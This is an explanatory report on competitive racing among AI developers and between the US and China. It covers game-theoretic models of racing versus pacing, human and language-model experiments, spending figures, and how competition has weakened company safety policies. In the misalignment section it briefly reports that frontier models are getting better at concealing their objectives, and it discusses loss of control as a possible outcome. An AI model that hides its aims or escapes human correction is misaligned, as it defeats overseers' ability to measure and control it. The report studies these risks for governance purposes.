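# What happens if AI companies and great powers keep racing, and why the course is hard to change

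## The competitors and the path they are on

A handful of companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to sell access to them. The two countries' governments also compete over AI, because officials on both sides expect it to determine much of future economic and military power. As of December 2026, no law or treaty limits how capable these systems may become or how quickly they may improve.

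People disagree about whether this is a single race and how dangerous it is. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the two countries risk driving all of humanity "off a cliff". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is. They compare the American alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

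### What the companies are building

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on numbers called parameters, which computers adjust during training until the model does well on its training tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models.

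Training and running a model takes *compute*, or computing power. Companies often measure it by the electricity their data centers draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. ABC News reports that SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in mid-2026 and aims for more than 10 in 2027.

The leading American developers mostly keep their best models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Several Chinese developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These releases would complicate any later attempt at control, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

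The race is heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI has no agreed definition, but people usually mean AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can happen because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They reward behavior during training, and the model ends up with whatever aims produce that behavior. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that researchers do not know even in principle how to inspect a model's underlying motivations properly. That is a strong claim, and the institute has long been worried about AI, but Anthropic,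 which builds the Claude models, told prospective shareholders something close to it in October 2026. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline as a result, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

### Who is competing, and for what

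The main American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their ranking changes quickly. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead might not last. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, said the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

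All the competitors want revenue, and most want something more. OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI that benefits everyone. Anthropic's founders hold that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who worry about safety should be among the leaders, and the company has committed to working with free societies against authoritarian uses of AI. Google has a search and cloud business to defend, while SpaceXAI is trying to catch up through sheer computing capacity. In China, Alibaba wants to supply machine thinking as a commodity, like electricity. In a speech quoted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), its chief executive, Eddie Wu, talks of machines one day doing 1,000 times as much thinking as people. Tencent can put AI into its messaging app WeChat, which most of China already uses. Zhipu, a startup that trades abroad as Z.ai, sells models to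 businesses and developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that AGI comes before profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). The US government wants to keep its country's technological lead, and the Chinese government wants to depend less on foreign technology and to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The race between companies and the race between countries intensify each other. DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model in January 2025 became a matter of national standing within days, when the Democratic leader in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In September 2026 Alibaba announced a new chip and larger models just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and some analysts told the Associated Press that such advances strengthen Beijing's position in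 negotiations. Governments also affect what companies do. For example, American export limits keep the best chips from Chinese developers, who respond by designing their own and getting more out of the compute they have. American executives call for an overall slowdown but also warn about Chinese AI, and those warnings make it hard to defend slowing down alone.

But companies compete with rivals in their own country too, and can clash with their own government. DeepSeek had refused outside money for years, but took it in 2026 amid pressure from Chinese rivals such as ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic is in open conflict with the US government. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance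 and fully autonomous weapons.

The competitors are not always pursuing the same goal. According to the summary of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress" because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. Liang's remarks partly fit this account. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese-language account of his investor meeting, he ranks cost first among the factors that will decide the competition and time second. Yet he also describes AGI as DeepSeek's one main focus, with AI eventually helping people build more advanced AI. Wu calls the same mechanism, recursive self-improvement, the path to superintelligence, according to 李's report from Alibaba's conference, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026). Both men were addressing audiences that reward ambition, which is a reason to discount their claims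 somewhat. Still, their remarks make it hard to maintain that only Americans are aiming at superintelligence.

### Why rivals may race when neither wants to

*Racing* means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. *Pacing* means slowing gains in capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The *prisoner's dilemma*, a simple model from game theory, explains how two developers could both prefer pacing but race anyway.

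In the original story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the example below, two AI developers, A and B, take the suspects' place. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
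| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. Both racing is the game's only *equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A promise to pace does not help unless something enforces it, because each side gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

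As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving their successors, and that it will accept most forms of pacing only if the whole industry does. In the table's terms, this roughly means that it prefers 3 to 2 but will not volunteer for 1.

How well the model fits depends heavily on the 4, the payoff for racing alone. A developer that races alone to superintelligence might lose control of it, which would make winning worth much less. If each 4 becomes a 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, pacing becomes the best reply to pacing, racing is still the best reply to racing, and the game has two equilibria. The players then have a problem of trust, which is easier to solve than a temptation to cheat. Much therefore depends on what the competitors believe about the danger, and on whether they believe the same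 thing. The real contests also have more than two players, who move repeatedly and can partly observe one another.

### What "continuing on the current path" assumes

"The current path" means that companies and governments keep behaving as they did in December 2026. The laws and voluntary safety policies of that date stay in place, and nobody adds a binding limit on how capable AI may become or how fast. Competition is "unconstrained" only in the sense that no such limit exists. Developers still face state AI laws, lawsuits, export rules and their own published policies, but none of these caps capability.

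The competitors' habits stay the same as the technology improves, so they are applied to ever stronger systems. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. Testing a model and then releasing it might be adequate for today's systems but hopeless for those of 2028.

This report describes what would happen if the current path continued, without predicting that it will. Several things would end that path, including a treaty that caps AI capability or an enforceable agreement among developers. Trump and Xi were due to continue their dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "superintelligence", in Shenzhen in November 2026, but such talks would not change the path unless they produced a binding limit.

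The condition also leaves open how much of any harm competition would cause, since a single developer without rivals could build a misaligned system too. The useful comparison is therefore with a world that develops the same technology more slowly. Barnett and Scher say that racing makes it harder to be cautious, to do the necessary alignment research and to notice signs of danger.

### Four ways of governing AI

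Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and the current path is easiest to understand when compared with the alternatives.

Their preferred course is an internationally coordinated halt. Countries would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to find dangerous AI projects anywhere and shut them down. They would then stop frontier development, possibly for decades, until researchers can show how to continue safely.

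In a US national project, the American government becomes heavily involved in AI development, denies powerful AI to China and other adversaries, and races to superintelligence to impose its terms on everyone else. The plan could fail if the United States loses its lead, suffers theft or sabotage, ends up in a war, loses control of AI systems that are rapidly improving their successors, or cannot turn better technology into stable international control.

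Under light-touch regulation, private companies stay in charge and governments intervene little. Under a threat of sabotage, the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. Each must be able to see what the others are doing and act before any of them gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower its rivals. Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI projects must therefore be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments in.

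They rate each of the four on its risk of four kinds of disaster. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
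| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgments and are not based on measurement. The first column in particular depends on their view that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks alignment is easier would lower the "high" ratings in that column. That reader would then choose between a national project and light-touch regulation based on whether they fear war and dictatorship more than terrorists with powerful AI.

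The current path is closest to light-touch regulation, where Barnett and Scher placed the world in 2025. They doubt that it can last, because they find it hard to imagine governments standing aside once private companies build systems that could, for example, help create new weapons of mass destruction. Export controls and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggest that governments have already begun to step in, and Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Barnett and Scher also expect real events to mix their four types. For instance, a threat of sabotage could arise while companies are still in charge.

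The current path could lead to at least four outcomes, and one may lead to another. People could lose control of AI systems and be unable to correct, restrain or shut down those that act against their interests. One country or company could gain a decisive advantage and dictate terms to the rest. Fear of that result could drive rivals to sabotage each other's projects, which could lead to a crisis or war. Or the rivalry could continue for many years without a winner, with some chance of disaster each year.

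## When racing pays: formal models of competition under shared risk

Whoever sets up a prisoner's dilemma has to choose the payoffs. Economists and AI researchers have built models that instead derive the payoffs from conditions such as the number of competitors, the level of danger and the pace of safety research. These models show when a company that cares only about its own profit would slow down. They also lead to conflicting advice on whether competitors should know more about one another.

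### Skill, safety and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

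A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility and ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more hostility, and rises with a larger µ, which makes skill matter more relative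 to corner-cutting.

Knowing about rivals makes things worse. Suppose everyone's skill is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stops trying to win once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so that is the level the leader chooses. The closer the race, the less safety there is. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

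| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Hostility matters a great deal here. If e falls to 0.5, five teams that know nothing face a 20% risk instead of 60%.

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take large risks, and if skill matters enough, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

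Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

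The same cutoff determines how extra resources affect the risk of doom. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but in a less crowded market they also leave room for safety work and can lower the risk. Restricting compute in such a market could therefore make doom more likely.

### When pacing beats racing

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself.

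Each firm picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate rises or stays the same as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

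Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, which is larger than α − β.

Start with both firms exactly on the threshold, each earning a profit of 1. If both pace, they advance at speed g without risk, and profits grow at rate g(α − β). The total discounted value is

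1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, the value is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side of the condition is the risk that racing adds, and the right side is the growth that pacing gives up. If the hazard rises during the race, the condition still applies, using the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

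If r = 0.25, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with time in years, the cutoff hazard is 0.10. Pacing is worth 6.67 years of current profit. Racing is worth 10 years of current profit at a hazard of 0.05 and 5 years at a hazard of 0.15.

At a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster every year, a race that never stops would end in disaster after 20 years on average. Profit-maximizing firms would still choose such a race because they count a catastrophe only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about what the rest of society would lose.

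### Why racing can survive when pacing is better for both

The firms may not pace even when pacing is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, and the two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. If the 0.2 above is split into α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the second cutoff is 0.20.

| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
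| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, either firm can secure at least the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does. Permanent pacing cannot hold.

In the middle row, between the two cutoffs, the leader is better off slowing down only if its rival does too. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. Slowing together costs the leader less, because it avoids the (1 − g)β it would have lost to the rival's extra progress. A firm level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow alone, because the rival will carry the frontier forward and the danger will be the same.

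In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its racing rival catches up, and then races again. It earns 0.3396 in the paper's units, against 0.3448 if it had kept racing. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

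Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, pausing beats racing only if safety can catch up within about 1.3 years. Two firms that would have paced from the start may therefore do better to keep racing once they are above the threshold, even though the danger per year is the same.

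### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. But real developers use new AI systems internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it, and a rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead, and the higher profits that come with it, after the rival starts racing too.

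In the middle region, pacing works only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the lag can be at most about four years at a hazard of 0.15, and about eight months at a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff. As a remedy, the paper suggests placing outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, inside the companies to report on internal progress.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing more about rivals raises the risk, because teams choose only once and cut corners to stay ahead when they learn how close their rivals are. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also respond to a rival's restraint with their own, and they have less reason to cheat if they expect the rival to notice. Repeated adjustment is closer to the AI industry, where companies watch each other continuously, but the one-time choice may fit the last months before a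 breakthrough that everyone expects to be decisive.

Even when firms can react, transparency has a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that can never restart once they stop. Only further development is dangerous in this model, so stopping ends the risk. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But with faster news, each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Moderate improvements in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and still better monitoring restores it.

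### How much speed the contest adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to use for research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they use half their compute for this research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profit, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

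Gan asks how much safer an extra month must make the world before a company accepts the delay. A racing company accepts it only if the month lowers the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. This number has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- Shared hazard adds 0.50 points, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
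- The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5 points, because a month's delay gives rivals better odds of winning.

Under the common rule only discounting remains, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

The 7.5 is a residual rather than a measured value. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calculation shows only that if companies race this hard despite this much danger, impatience and indifference to shared risk are not enough to explain it.

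The contest's share also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If companies are first made to count all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. No single split is correct, because the two causes, the contest and shared hazard, multiply each other. When racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause on average.

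Some of Gan's other results matter more for policy:

- Risk is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.
- If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.
- If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies race faster and risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

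The last result is a reason for caution about the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about restraint by one firm, because in their model rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to it. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving company keeps.

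Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace set by a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of this, because they often come after a delay and much of the research behind them can stay private.

### How people and language models play the race

These models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in the same kind of situation. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.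 The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

The winner's chance of losing all earnings rose with the share of Unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played. The positive findings came from later exploration of the data, and the strongest is that people copied their opponents. When two players were level, one who had just played Safe had about 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

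The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind tended to choose it less often.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had language models play the same game. It compared 420 records of play, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

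People's play was more varied than Claude Opus 5's, which the averages don't show. When the researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, people appeared in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two, both of which began with mutual safety. Instructions also strongly affected the models. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

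It is hard to say how much of this behavior is strategic. The researchers tested understanding of the game in detail on only one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how the race stood after a move only 22% of the time. We can infer little from this about much stronger models such as Claude Opus 5. In races with three to five players, adding rivals did not steadily increase Unsafe play in the two models tested. However, the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

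Neither experiment shows how a chief executive would behave with a company at stake. The experiment with human participants supports the theory's prediction that people respond to what a rival does, but it gives less reason to expect that greater danger alone will slow them down.

### Where the assumptions matter

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect. A company would have more reason to be careful if an accident mainly ruined that company, and less if the harm fell mostly on the public. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that only the leader creates danger. In Gan's model, every company's research adds to the danger, so a follower can reduce the total by slowing down. This weakens the excuse that one company's restraint would change nothing. Armstrong and colleagues leave out competitors hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory,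 which would have no reason to hold back.

*Safety progress from outside.* The rate of safety progress, g, is fixed in the model, but in reality developers do much of the safety research themselves. If racing pulls compute away from that research and g falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoff in the worked example rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so a hazard of 0.12 would no longer support pacing. But more capable models may speed up safety research, in which case a pause would also lower g. The firms in the model can also see exactly where the threshold is, which nobody can do today.

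The model treats each firm as a single rational player and assumes that both firms agree on the hazard. If one believes it is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.15, the more optimistic firm expects to do better by racing whatever its rival does, so a single skeptic among the leaders is enough to make pacing fail. Pacing can also fail when firms doubt each other's judgment. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational and would prefer to stop together.

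A real company is also made up of investors, staff and managers who want different things, rather than being a single player. It has bills to pay, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* development costs nothing, and a firm that pauses keeps earning its current profit as long as no disaster happens and its rival does not advance. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers, on the promise of much better models, may not be able to pause for long.

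## How commercial pressure sets the pace inside companies

Technology companies have already promised much of the money that frontier AI will need. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some unrelated items. Because of the building boom, Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in (negative free cash flow).

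Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

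The companies that build this capacity use some of it for their own products and rent out much of the rest. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure because they have to pay their computing bills whether or not their latest model sells.

Fixed bills make losing customers more costly. In an invented example, a developer owes $1 billion a month for computing and earns $1.2 billion a month from sales. If it delays its next model and a quarter of its customers leave for a rival, sales fall to $0.9 billion, and a monthly profit of $200 million becomes a loss of $100 million. If it could also cut its computing bill by a quarter, it would still make $150 million. A developer with the same bill but no rivals would lose much less from a delay, because its customers would have nowhere better to go.

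Revenue is less closely tied to having the best model. Axios credited Anthropic's commercial lead in mid-2026 largely to its early focus on business customers, and DeepSeek became known for its low cost. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon only third overall, but it matched Anthropic's best public model as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. A company can therefore earn money without leading on everything, but it needs to lead on something customers want, and rivals' releases keep eroding its advantage.

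### A new model every two weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, lists five models from Google and OpenAI with dates between November 10 and November 18.

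These figures somewhat exaggerate the pace. Models in one family can share much of their training, so Google did not start from scratch every two weeks. Release dates also don't show how long testing took, since a company can use a finished model internally for months before releasing it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a tight schedule makes tests worse. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, originally called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more comprehensive ones. Anthropic also reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and was better as a result. The longer interval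 allowed more careful work, but it also let smaller upgrades go longer without a full round of tests.

The current policy makes a similar trade by allowing Anthropic's Risk Reports, its broadest public assessments of danger, to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A company releasing models at Google's pace could put out two more in that time. Testing is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confirming a model had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research now took more subjective judgment than it would like.

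Investors may tolerate more delay than this link between debt and deadlines implies. On November 30, 2026, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

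One morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have bought because they expected the next model to be very powerful. Still, the reaction makes it harder for an executive to claim that shareholders would never accept a delay.

### How rivals enter the safety policies

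Competition also appears in the companies' written rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well.

Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The first version, from December 2023, had no such exception and allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk, after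 safeguards, was "medium" or lower.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

The argument for the clause is that a second dangerous system adds less risk once a careless rival has released one. But each company can make that argument in turn, and many small added risks can amount to a large one. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its own conditions.

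Anthropic once promised more, accepting in its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. By May 2025, a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed an exception much like OpenAI's. It said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

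In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this revision the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet, so it dropped the commitment because of a situation it expected, before any rival had forced the choice.

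The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
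| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That may well be the most likely case, and it is the one in which caution puts a company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the table, but it does not commit to doing so.

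A conditional promise can still be useful, because a company that promises to slow down no matter what gives its rivals no reason to reciprocate. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them some reason to be careful, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful and can show it, so a single secretive company can release Anthropic from it. The promise to use a large lead for safety resembles Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which a leader gives up only a little profit by slowing until its rival catches up.

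A company can also rewrite its own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic put five versions of the rules into effect between February and July 2026, although it describes the changes in the second as mostly clarifications.

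### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real", but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can set off a "Race to the Top". The company would show that responsible practices are possible and then use market-like forces to spread them. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

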